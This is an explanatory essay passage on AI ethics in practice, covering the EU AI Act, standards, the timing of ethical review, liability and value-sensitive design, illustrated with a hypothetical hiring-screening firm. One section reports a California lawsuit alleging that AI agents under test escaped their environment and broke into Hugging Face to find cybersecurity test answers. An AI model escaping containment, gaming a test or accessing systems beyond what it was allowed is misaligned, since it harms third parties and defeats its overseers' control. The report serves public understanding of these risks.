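To make its own principles practical, the expert group wrote a list of questions. The April 2019 guidelines included a trial version arranged under the seven requirements. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* gave June as the start of a piloting phase, and Freshfields' *Building trustworthy AI* reported that the group would use the feedback to revise the list in early 2020. The group released the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), in July 2020, and it was also available as an online questionnaire.

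Teams use ALTAI to assess their own systems. The questions on human oversight cover whether the team has taken steps to stop users relying too heavily on the system, and whether someone can halt it safely. The questions on fairness cover whether the data represent the people the system will affect, which definition of fairness the team uses, whether it considered other definitions, and how it measures the result.

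The questions about definitions are useful to the screening firm because they reveal a hidden choice. An engineer who has to write down the alternatives will probably discover the conflict between error rates. But the firm could answer honestly and completely whichever of the measures discussed above it chose. It could also fill in the questionnaire a week before launch, when the definition of a suited applicant would be hard to change.

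Researchers from SE-ML, a project that catalogues good engineering practice for machine learning, analysed the guidelines and concluded that they do not specify actions for the people who build AI systems. They searched academic papers and practitioners' writing for methods that would help, and identified 14 practices across the seven requirements. This is a reasonable solution for parts of engineering where an accepted method exists, but it does not settle which definition of fairness to use.

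Few researchers have studied what happens when organisations use such lists. *Brokering Ethics*, by Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, reports on interviews with 22 people in early 2025 about a similar tool, the Data Ethics Canvas. The Canvas is a single page of questions about where data come from, whom a project affects and how to reduce harm. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, publishes it and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. Anyone can use it at any stage of a project.

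Interviewees used the Canvas to assess projects, teach colleagues about data ethics and start wider changes in how their organisations handled data. It helped people from different departments discuss a project in the same terms. But the Canvas gave them little guidance, and whether discussion led to anything depended heavily on individuals willing to push their organisations. Worth and colleagues recommended clearer instructions and more evaluation, partly so that organisations would not overestimate what an assessment had achieved.

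Most interviewees supported the Canvas, and seven worked for its publisher, so they may have overstated its benefits. This makes the difficulties they reported more convincing. If committed users in middle and senior jobs struggled to turn answers into changes, a junior engineer with a launch deadline would probably find it harder. The interviews did not cover the details of particular projects, so they cannot show how often the Canvas changed a design.

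### From seven requirements to legal duties

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned much of the guidelines into legal duties. In its preamble, *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles alongside the Act's binding rules, and *Recital 7*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

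The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some transparency from others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system, so the screening firm would have to meet those duties if it sold its product in Europe.

The duties for high-risk systems follow the guidelines closely in places and hardly at all in others:

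| Requirement in the guidelines | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks; achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Check how the data were collected and whether they suit the purpose (Article 10); data protection law also applies |
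| Transparency | Keep technical records and logs; give customers instructions that explain the system's performance and limits (Articles 11 to 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examine data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No matching general duty; the Act encourages voluntary codes |
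| Accountability | Run a quality management system and assess conformity before sale (Articles 17 and 43) |

These duties require a firm to manage risk throughout the system's life, examine its data before selling the model, test both during development and before release, and keep monitoring the product once customers are using it. On paper, this is close to ethics alongside development. For larger companies, the fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

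Article 10 of the Act requires the screening firm to look for bias but does not specify which error rate to equalise. The firm also assesses its own hiring system, though an authority can investigate later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that among the high-risk uses the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

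Even measuring bias creates a legal problem, because comparing error rates by ethnicity or disability requires the firm to hold data about applicants that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymous data are not enough. They have to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus gives companies that use high-risk systems a similar permission, so an employer could test the screening model on its own applicants. Keeping the data from other parties protects applicants' privacy but may make it harder for an outsider to repeat the firm's test.

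Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the principled approach could count as a success if it led to unified regulation with clear duties of loyalty to users and to the people whose data a system uses. The Act provides common rules and penalties, but under it the screening firm does not owe a rejected applicant the loyalty that a doctor owes a patient.

### Acceptable risk and trust

Article 9 of the Act requires a developer to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the risk that remains is acceptable. Some legal scholars object that this equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. The Commission says the rules are meant to foster trustworthy AI, but someone can accept a risk without trusting the people responsible for it, as a passenger might with the only airline that flies to a remote island.

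The objection is stronger when one group judges a risk and another bears it. Suppose the screening firm finds that its model wrongly rejects suitable applicants slightly more often if they have a disability, and decides that the difference is acceptable. The firm and its customers save money, while the applicants lose interviews and had no part in the decision. They may reasonably distrust the firm even if its calculation was careful. A calculation of remaining risk can leave out the conduct of the people behind a system, which the expert group included in its definition of trustworthy AI, and the rights that the group treated as absolute.

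The best defence of the Act is that authorities need rules they can check. Product safety law has long relied on acceptable risk, and no law can order people to feel trust. The Act also bans some uses outright instead of weighing whether their risk is acceptable. Its nine prohibited practices include social scoring and certain kinds of biometric surveillance, so some of the red lines missing from the guidelines eventually became law.

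That defence works well for a surgical robot, because nearly everyone agrees that injuring a patient is bad and engineers can estimate how often it will happen. It works less well for hiring, where people disagree about which outcomes are unfair. An authority could check that the firm had judged its remaining risk acceptable, but it might have no agreed basis for deciding whether the firm was right.

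### Technical standards

Much of the missing detail is supposed to come from technical standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must prove in another way that it complies with the law.

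In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that they missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and it was still the only one later that month.

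EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17: how a company governs its AI work, controls it from design to withdrawal, and documents it. These procedures matter because a firm that cannot say who approved a new version of its model will struggle to correct a mistake. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that "This standard changes everything," but it changes less for the screening firm, because a company can follow excellent procedures and still use a badly chosen definition of a suited applicant.

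The same limit applies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and assessments of risk and effects on people, and companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet them. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not any particular model. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not a harmonised standard under the Act, so companies that meet it are not presumed to comply with the law.

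Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping are still in preparation. A future standard could go further and specify a fairness measure for hiring, which would make the screening firm's work easier. But a technical committee would then be deciding a question of justice that the guidelines and the Act left open, and few of the affected job applicants would know the committee existed.

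### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models |
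| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the Omnibus delayed them without fixing this. Applicants have the opposite complaint, since they will wait another 16 months for protection that EU governments had already agreed to. Both complaints are fair, because a company can hardly be sure of meeting a duty before it knows what proof the authorities will accept,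 and applicants will bear the consequences of a delay that other bodies caused.

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus relaxed the original Act's requirement that companies ensure staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. This gives weaker protection against recruiters who defer to a score without knowing what it means.

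National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the law as a general pause. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and older laws on discrimination and data protection also apply. The screening firm would be unwise to wait until late 2027 to examine its training data, because by then it may have built several versions of the product on that data.

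Still, the Omnibus gives the firm a reason to launch early. A company that lawfully sold a high-risk system before its deadline can usually keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A firm that launched in November 2027 could therefore sell an unchanged model for years, while a competitor that launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. The exemption also gives the first firm a reason to avoid redesigning its model, even if a redesign would make it fairer. Much will depend on whether authorities treat retraining a model on data from new applicants as a significant change.

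## The arguments for acting early and for waiting

Before a product exists, nobody can be sure how people will use it, and a team may spend months preventing a harm that would never have happened. These are better reasons to postpone ethical work than the money the screening firm could save by launching before the EU's deadline and leaving its model alone afterwards.

### Collingridge's dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that this is rarely possible. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

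Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Later everyone could see the damage, but many other technologies had come to depend on the car, and changing one meant changing the rest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political obstacle. Groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it as it is.

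Software can become just as hard to change. Suppose the screening firm has been selling its model for two years. Its customers have connected the scores to their personnel systems, recruiters have learned to treat 0.7 as a good score, and the sales staff have promised that scores will stay comparable from year to year. If the firm now wants to change what counts as a suitable applicant, all of these people have a reason to object.

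Croy thought Collingridge had made the choice too stark. The electric car was a new product in 1990, but people could predict far more about it than they could have about cars in 1908. Most technologies, including hiring software, fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Employers had decades of experience with biased ratings before anyone trained a model on them, so that problem was easy to foresee. It would have been much harder to guess that a language model might favour covering letters written by certain other models.

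### Ethics as a continuing process

The philosopher James Moor wanted ethicists to start early despite the uncertainty. Moor (2009) argued in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, first published in 2005, that the outcome of technological development is not inevitable, because people can choose which technologies to develop and how to use them. He was concerned with genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. He proposed that ethical work continue before, during and after development, that ethicists collaborate closely with scientists and engineers, and that they give more specific guidance than they could by applying a general moral theory.

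The proposal about timing grew out of Moor's work on nanotechnology with another philosopher, John Weckert. Nanotechnology had produced so few products that there was little to assess, so they proposed assessing it repeatedly. An early judgement could then be tentative, because it would be revisited when more was known.

*Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) summarises Moor's division of the life of a technology into three stages. In the introduction stage, a few people use expensive early versions. In the permeation stage, prices fall and use spreads. In the power stage, the technology is cheap and common and affects most people in some way. Moor expected ethical problems to multiply as a technology moved through these stages, because more users find more uses for it. Brey added an earlier research and development stage, when there may be no product yet.

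Even at that point, Brey thought, ethicists can proceed in two ways. They can consider only problems that would arise in almost any version of the technology. For example, planners of nuclear power stations knew that any design would produce radioactive waste. Or ethicists can forecast particular products and uses, which reveals more problems but with less certainty. The screening firm can safely predict that a model trained on past managers' decisions will tend to repeat them. It might also forecast that customers will one day use the same scores to choose whom to make redundant. The firm should act on the safe prediction in its first week, but it could reasonably just write the forecast down and check on it later.

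In 2025 Brey reviewed the two decades since Moor's paper. In the early 2000s, he wrote, ethicists of technology mostly reacted to products already in use, worked in separate fields, had few methods of their own and rarely influenced policy. By 2025 most research in the field concerned emerging technologies, funders expected it to be useful to policymakers, and companies and governments employed ethicists. He thought the field was still partly fragmented. Brey was assessing a field he had helped to build, and the changes he lists concern the work of ethicists. They are not evidence that engineers built better products as a result.

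### The case for acting early

The practical argument for addressing ethics early is that each decision in a project depends on earlier ones. If someone objects in the first week to the screening firm's target variable, the team edits a planning document. If the objection comes after release, the team has to repeat nearly every step and explain to customers why last year's scores were wrong.

Late repair also cannot undo some harm. The firm can retrain its model, but it cannot give rejected applicants the jobs they would have had, and most of them will never learn that they had grounds for a complaint. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a rough consensus that people should settle the norms for autonomous AI before they use it, because some developments are irreversible. She adds that regulation after the fact is still normal in practice.

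The philosopher Seth Lazar set out in 2025 when this kind of work, which he calls anticipatory ethics, is most worth doing. He named four conditions:

- The technology is improving rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its widespread use could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

Lazar thought AI clearly met every condition except the one about the short gap, which he called contentious. Other researchers had pointed out that organisations often take years to adopt an invention. He replied that much of the world already runs on software owned by companies that build or finance advanced AI, so a new model can reach billions of people through an update. The last condition matters too, because designers can change how an AI system behaves, whereas an ethicist can advise on whether to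 permit human cloning but has little say in how cloning works.

Lazar cited discrimination by machine-learning systems as evidence that anticipation helps. He argued that the harm had been smaller than a reader of the research might have feared, because researchers had warned about it early and shown how to reduce it. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of the best-known research also examined products that were already in use, including ProPublica's work and the tests of face-analysis software. Those findings could help developers of later systems, but they came too late for the people already misjudged.

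Lazar also limited how far ahead ethicists should look. His "technological horizon" covers the futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know of present AI and institutions. Within it, he advises ethicists to take a capability that today's systems might plausibly acquire and work out which harms it would make more likely in the world as it is, rather than predict how everything will turn out. For example, if AI agents can carry out long tasks unsupervised, and a few large companies own the platforms where they work, then agents will probably concentrate power in those companies. Other forces may prevent that outcome, but designers and lawmakers can already work on the risk.

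He was less sure about AI that would transform every part of society. He thought it might fall within the horizon if it resembled present systems and arrived in a world much like today's, but he accepted that experts disagree about both conditions. The limit is therefore imprecise, since people who agree on the method can still disagree about whether a given future is too distant to study.

### The case for waiting

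People who favour judging a technology later can point to early forecasts that proved far too simple, some of which Lazar collected. Writers predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone among people who agreed with them, and that AI-generated text and images would wreck democratic institutions. Ethicists who reason only from a technology's properties tend to miss what people will do with it.

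In a reply to Moor, David Sanford Horner doubted that anyone could prepare for radically new technologies by anticipating their effects. He cited incomplete information, sudden breaks in trends, and the "Oedipus effect", in which a prediction influences the events it concerns. If the screening firm announces that its model will look for unexplained gaps in a CV, applicants will start explaining or hiding them, and the data the firm used for its prediction will no longer describe its applicants. Horner also mentioned revenge effects, in which a technology creates new problems.

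Waiting allows better-informed judgements, because people who study an established technology can use data about actual products, uses and effects (Brey, 2017). After a year of sales, the screening firm would know whom the model rejected, how often recruiters overruled it and whether customers used it for jobs it was never meant for, all of which it would have to guess before release.

Concern about future dangers may also draw attention away from present ones. Spiegel thinks people overestimate distant dangers, such as armed AI that wipes out humanity, and underestimate damage from existing systems, such as the loss of privacy. A team that spends its ethics budget on remote possibilities may have none left to compare this month's selection rates. Lazar answered that concern for one problem does not necessarily reduce concern for another, and that only evidence can show whether it does. His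 answer is persuasive for society as a whole, where public interest in AI can grow, but less so for the screening firm, which has a fixed number of staff and a launch date.

Independence is another reason to wait. An ethicist who helped choose the target variable is a poor judge of it later, because criticizing it would mean criticizing their own work. An outsider who first sees the finished product doesn't have that conflict of interest. This is a reason to have someone else review the product later, which the firm could do while still addressing ethics during development.

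The remaining argument for waiting is that actual harm is easier to prove than predicted harm. When Derek Mobley sued Workday, he could point to real job applications and rejections. A critic who had objected to the software's design before anyone used it could only have predicted what might happen, and the company could have answered with a more favorable prediction. Once a harm has happened, the two sides can at least argue about the same events. But this evidence exists only after people have been harmed, usually without their consent.

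### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose the screening firm suspects a problem and must decide whether to deal with it now or after release. As an illustration, let:

- c be the cost of the precaution
- q be the chance that the problem is real
- C be the cost of repairing it after release
- H be the harm it does in the meantime.

If the firm acts early, it pays c whether or not the problem is real. If it waits, it avoids that cost, but with probability q there will be a repair and some harm to applicants. The average cost of waiting is therefore q(C + H), and acting early is better when

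q(C + H) > c

which is the same as q > c/(C + H). The table applies this to two suspected problems, with invented figures in weeks of work.

| | The model penalises gaps in employment | Recruiters misread a label on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution (c) | 1 | 1 |
| Late repair (C) | 4 | 1 |
| Harm meanwhile (H) | 16 | 1 |
| C + H | 20 | 2 |
| Act early if q is above | 5% | 50% |

The firm should deal with the employment gaps now, even if it thinks there is only a one in ten chance of a problem. If the label has the same odds of causing a problem, the firm should leave it alone and see whether recruiters complain. This difference seems to explain much of the dispute about timing, because people who favour early action tend to have serious, lasting harms in mind, while people who favour waiting are often thinking of mistakes that a team can fix in an afternoon.

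The rule leaves out several things, including what the firm could learn by waiting a little. Suppose it can test the model on past applications before launch for 0.2 weeks of work, and fixing the employment-gap problem at that point would take 3 weeks. If q is 10 per cent, the average costs are:

- acting now: 1
- waiting until after release: 0.1 × 20 = 2
- testing before launch: 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5

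Testing costs the least, although under the simple rule the firm would act now. The comparison assumes that the test always finds the problem, which is optimistic if few past applicants had long gaps. Still, it shows that a firm often doesn't have to choose between acting early and acting late, because it can delay a decision until it knows more and still make it before anyone gets hurt.

The rule also depends on the precaution working. If it works only half the time, the threshold for the employment gaps rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The threshold for the label rises to 100 per cent, so the firm should never take that precaution. Early guesses about a remedy are as uncertain as early guesses about a problem. If a team deletes employment gaps, for example, its model may reconstruct them from the dates of each job.

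The rule also works less well for very large harms, because the threshold approaches zero as H grows and a tiny change in q can then reverse the decision. The EU expert group had this problem with long-term risk. Some people would also refuse to include certain harms in the calculation. If the firm regards equal treatment as a right, it can't excuse a violation by showing that preventing it would have taken an extra week.

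### Making mistakes easier to correct

Collingridge would have objected to using q at all. He thought people developing a new technology act in ignorance, unable to list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach a probability to each. He proposed that they stop trying to predict and instead prefer "corrigible" decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon undo it. In the terms of the illustration, he wanted to make C and H small, so that guessing q correctly would matter less.

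The screening firm could do this fairly easily, without knowing what will go wrong. It could keep its previous model ready to switch back on, record which version scored each applicant, start with a single customer, and write contracts that allow the scores to change.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that later researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging closely with the rest of his work. One neglected part is his advice to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on just one. A system of many small units is easier to redirect than one with a few very large units. An employer that sends every job application through one company's model has given up that flexibility, as has a screening firm that builds its whole product on another developer's language model.

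Croy had a good objection to the remedy. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer cannot spend the entire budget on it. Deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said was impossible to predict. In 1908, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be any to monitor. Croy concluded that developers should include some corrigible options among those they pursue, and rely on them more where experience has shown that failures are dangerous.

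Croy's objection is weaker for software than it was for cars, because keeping an old version of a model costs so little that the firm does not need an accurate forecast to justify it. The objection is stronger for expensive safeguards, such as paying people to read a sample of rejected applications every month.

### Regulation and liability

The illustration adds the firm's spending on the precaution and the repair to the harm borne by applicants. If the firm counts only its own costs, it will act early on employment gaps when q is above c/C, or 25 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. Between those figures, waiting saves the firm money, but the added harm to applicants is greater than the saving.

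Governments can close this gap in two ways. They can regulate, which means ordering firms to take precautions before any harm occurs, or they can impose liability, which means making firms pay afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** A firm often knows more than an authority about its own risks. Liability lets it use that knowledge to choose its own precautions.
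- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could not afford the full damages has less reason to avoid causing harm, which favours regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may find a claim too expensive. This also favours regulation.
- **Administrative costs.** An authority has to supervise careful and careless firms alike, while courts become involved only when someone brings a claim.

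If the screening firm expected to pay for all the harm it caused, its threshold would fall from 25 per cent back to 5 per cent. If only one in eight of the applicants it harms will ever sue and win, the firm expects to pay for 2 of the 16 weeks' worth of harm, and its threshold is 1/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. Hiring is roughly like this, because a rejected applicant seldom sees how the software treated anyone else.

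Regulation has the opposite weakness, because it can require precautions that take more time than they save. Suppose an authority supervises ten similar firms and knows that one of them has the problem with employment gaps, but not which one. If it orders all ten to take the precaution, they spend 10 weeks in total to avoid losing 20, which is worthwhile. The same order for the misleading label would waste time, since the firms would spend 10 weeks to avoid losing 2.

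Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither regulation before harm nor liability after it is necessarily better, and that using both is generally best for society. An authority can require the precautions it knows most firms need, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives each firm a reason to look for dangers that only it can see. His comparison predates modern AI and assumes a court can value harm in money, so it fits a physical injury better than a lost opportunity. It still answers a simple version of the dispute over timing, because a law applied after harm occurs can change what a firm does beforehand, as long as the firm expects to pay damages.

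### Europe's new liability rules

The EU is about to use both approaches for AI, through the AI Act and a new law on defective products. The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new version, Directive 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

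The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses caused by the agent.

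Some of the details bear on Collingridge's dilemma. A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the product. But that control may continue through updates, so the company has to keep learning about the product after launch. It can be liable for harm caused by failing to provide an update that the product needed for safety. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one.

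None of this will help most of the screening firm's rejected applicants. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination or lost income alone does not support a claim, so an applicant would have to rely on discrimination law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The proposal gave discrimination in recruitment as an example, but the Commission later withdrew it.

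Some politicians want to replace the withdrawn liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to one system.

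### California's case against OpenAI

The European debate also concerns harm that occurs while a company is still testing a system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November. Hugging Face found that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had gained access to five customer datasets.

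California Attorney General Bonta's case is about decisions that OpenAI made during development. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards while experimenting with them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public. He alleges that it told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

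An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. Its reply may be fair as a complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any claim that the company was surprised, because a danger that every laboratory has identified is easier to foresee. The court will also have to guard against hindsight bias, since people who know that an attack happened tend to exaggerate how obvious it was beforehand.

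Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, but counting every person misled would produce a far larger sum. The other remedies he seeks could matter more. He has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the conduct. He has also used public nuisance law, which lets a court stop a continuing danger as well as punish past harm.

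At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. In those cases, as is usual, people complained about a product's effects after its release. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came before any release, so a company that left its ethical work until launch would have acted too late, as would a regulator that examined only finished products.

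## Methods for designing values into a system

If the screening firm starts its ethical work in the first week, its engineers can use one of several methods to turn a value, such as respect for applicants, step by step into something they can program and test. Most of these methods don't require an ethicist, though some of their inventors recommend having one.

Three similar phrases cause confusion here. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, define them as follows:

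- **Ethics in design** means that developers consider what a system is for and what will probably happen when people use it.
- **Ethics by design** concerns how the system behaves once people are using it, including limits on what it may do.
- **Ethics for designers** covers the codes, principles and laws that govern the developers.

If the firm's engineers debate whether to trust managers' ratings, they are doing ethics in design. If they build the software so that it can't reject anyone on its own, that is ethics by design. A professional code that forbids them to mislead customers is part of ethics for designers. Writers don't always keep to these definitions. For example, the Ethics by Design method, described below, is largely a set of tasks for developers, so it also covers ethics in design.

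### From a value to a feature

Design for values is a family of methods that translate stated values into design requirements. *Digital ethics by design* (Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, 2025) describes four phases: studying the context, identifying values, designing, and testing a prototype. A team repeats the phases as it learns more.

The screening firm would start by listing the people its software affects. Recruiters are direct stakeholders because they use it. Most applicants never see the software, so they are indirect stakeholders, although it affects them more than it affects recruiters. The team would then interview people from both groups. If several applicants said they could accept a rejection, but not one that nobody is willing to reconsider, the value they care about would be contestability.

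The Australian government's voluntary AI principles include contestability, meaning a timely process for challenging a system that significantly affects people. Developers might not have thought of this principle themselves. When Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national research agency about the principles, contestability came up in 8 interviews and reliability and safety in 19. The difference could be smaller in a hiring company, since research scientists may seldom build systems that judge individuals.

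Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *EKIP*, object that no amount of interviewing users will capture everyone's values, and that the values people mention may conflict. Unless someone decides which take priority, they warn, the result could be "nothing more than a series of prejudices". They would use published principles as a guide and hold workshops to find out what those principles mean for the people concerned. Their objection is strongest when a team treats interviews as a vote and weaker when it uses them to find problems it has missed, since one applicant with an unusual history can reveal a problem that a hundred others never had.

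The next step is to turn the value into a norm, a rule about what people should do or be able to do, and then turn the norm into design requirements. The firm's version might look like this:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Contestability |
| Norm | A rejected applicant can have a person reconsider the application while the job is still open |
| Requirement 1 | Each rejection message gives the main reasons and links to a challenge form |
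| Requirement 2 | The reviewer reads the application before seeing the model's score |
| Requirement 3 | The reviewer can put the applicant back on the shortlist |
| Requirement 4 | The employer cannot close a vacancy while a challenge is waiting |

The second requirement guards against reviewers who simply defer to the score. The fourth makes the challenge timely, because without it an applicant could win the challenge after someone else had taken the job. Another team might think an explanation and an email address were enough, so the firm should record why it chose each requirement. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of the whole product.

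To test a prototype, the firm could plant 40 applications that the model has misread and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct only 12, the challenge process is failing even though the form works. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) would turn such tests into gates that a project must pass at every stage. Separate gates check measurements, legal and procedural duties, and the system's carbon and water use. A gate is harder to ignore under deadline pressure than a paragraph in a design document. However, Catapang left testing the framework itself for later, and someone still has to decide how many of the 40 errors reviewers must correct for the project to pass.

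Design features cannot prevent some failures. Suppose an employer rejects 8,000 people a month, 5 per cent of them object, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewers would need 100 hours a month. If the employer pays for only 20, reviewers have three minutes for each case, however well the system's supplier has designed the form. The supplier could require a minimum number of review hours in its contract, but it would then have to enforce the contract against its customer.

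A system that passes a test before release can still become biased over time, so Raper and Coeckelbergh recommend regular checks. They would check it against its original requirements or those of the people it now affects. These two standards can give different results. If applicants later come to expect a detailed explanation, a system that gives one line of reasons could pass every original test and still disappoint them. The firm therefore needs to repeat some of the interviews as well as the tests.

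### When two values conflict

Suppose a firm's privacy engineers decide to delete rejected applicants' data after 14 days, while the form for challenging a rejection stays open for 30. Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict because reviewers can't reconsider an application that the firm has deleted.

Software can help a team notice such a conflict before building anything. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) expresses values as goals and turns them into structured requirements that a program can check for contradictions. It demonstrates this on a network of wearable medical sensors. One demonstration shows that the approach can work, but not that it finds more conflicts than a careful reader would. The program also can't find a conflict unless somebody has written down both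 rules.

The developers must then choose what to do. Sattlegger and her co-authors teach four strategies, which the screening firm could apply as follows:

- **Calculation.** The team scores each possible deletion date for privacy and contestability and picks the highest total. This requires a common scale for the two values, and people may reject any scale the team proposes.
- **Satisficing.** The team sets a minimum for each value and accepts any design that meets both, such as at least 21 days to object and no data kept beyond 45.
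- **Respecification.** The team looks again at what each value requires. If applicants mainly fear that employers will reuse their data, the firm could lock the records instead of deleting them early.
- **Innovation.** The team looks for a design that removes the conflict. The firm could send each applicant a digitally signed copy of the record and delete its own.

A scientist in the Australian interviews described a similar approach for genetic data, in which patients hold the key that decrypts their own genome. Innovation can shift work to someone else, even when it seems to require no one to give anything up. Under the signed-copy design, for example, applicants have to keep the file or they lose the right to object.

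### Three versions of the method

The American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design from around 1990. A team using it moves back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In conceptual investigations, the team works out what a value means and who has a claim to it. In empirical ones, it studies what people say and do. In technical ones, it examines how particular features support or obstruct the value. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) reports that researchers have applied the approach in more than 200 case studies. However, the approach has no fixed sequence of steps that a company can follow and later prove it followed.

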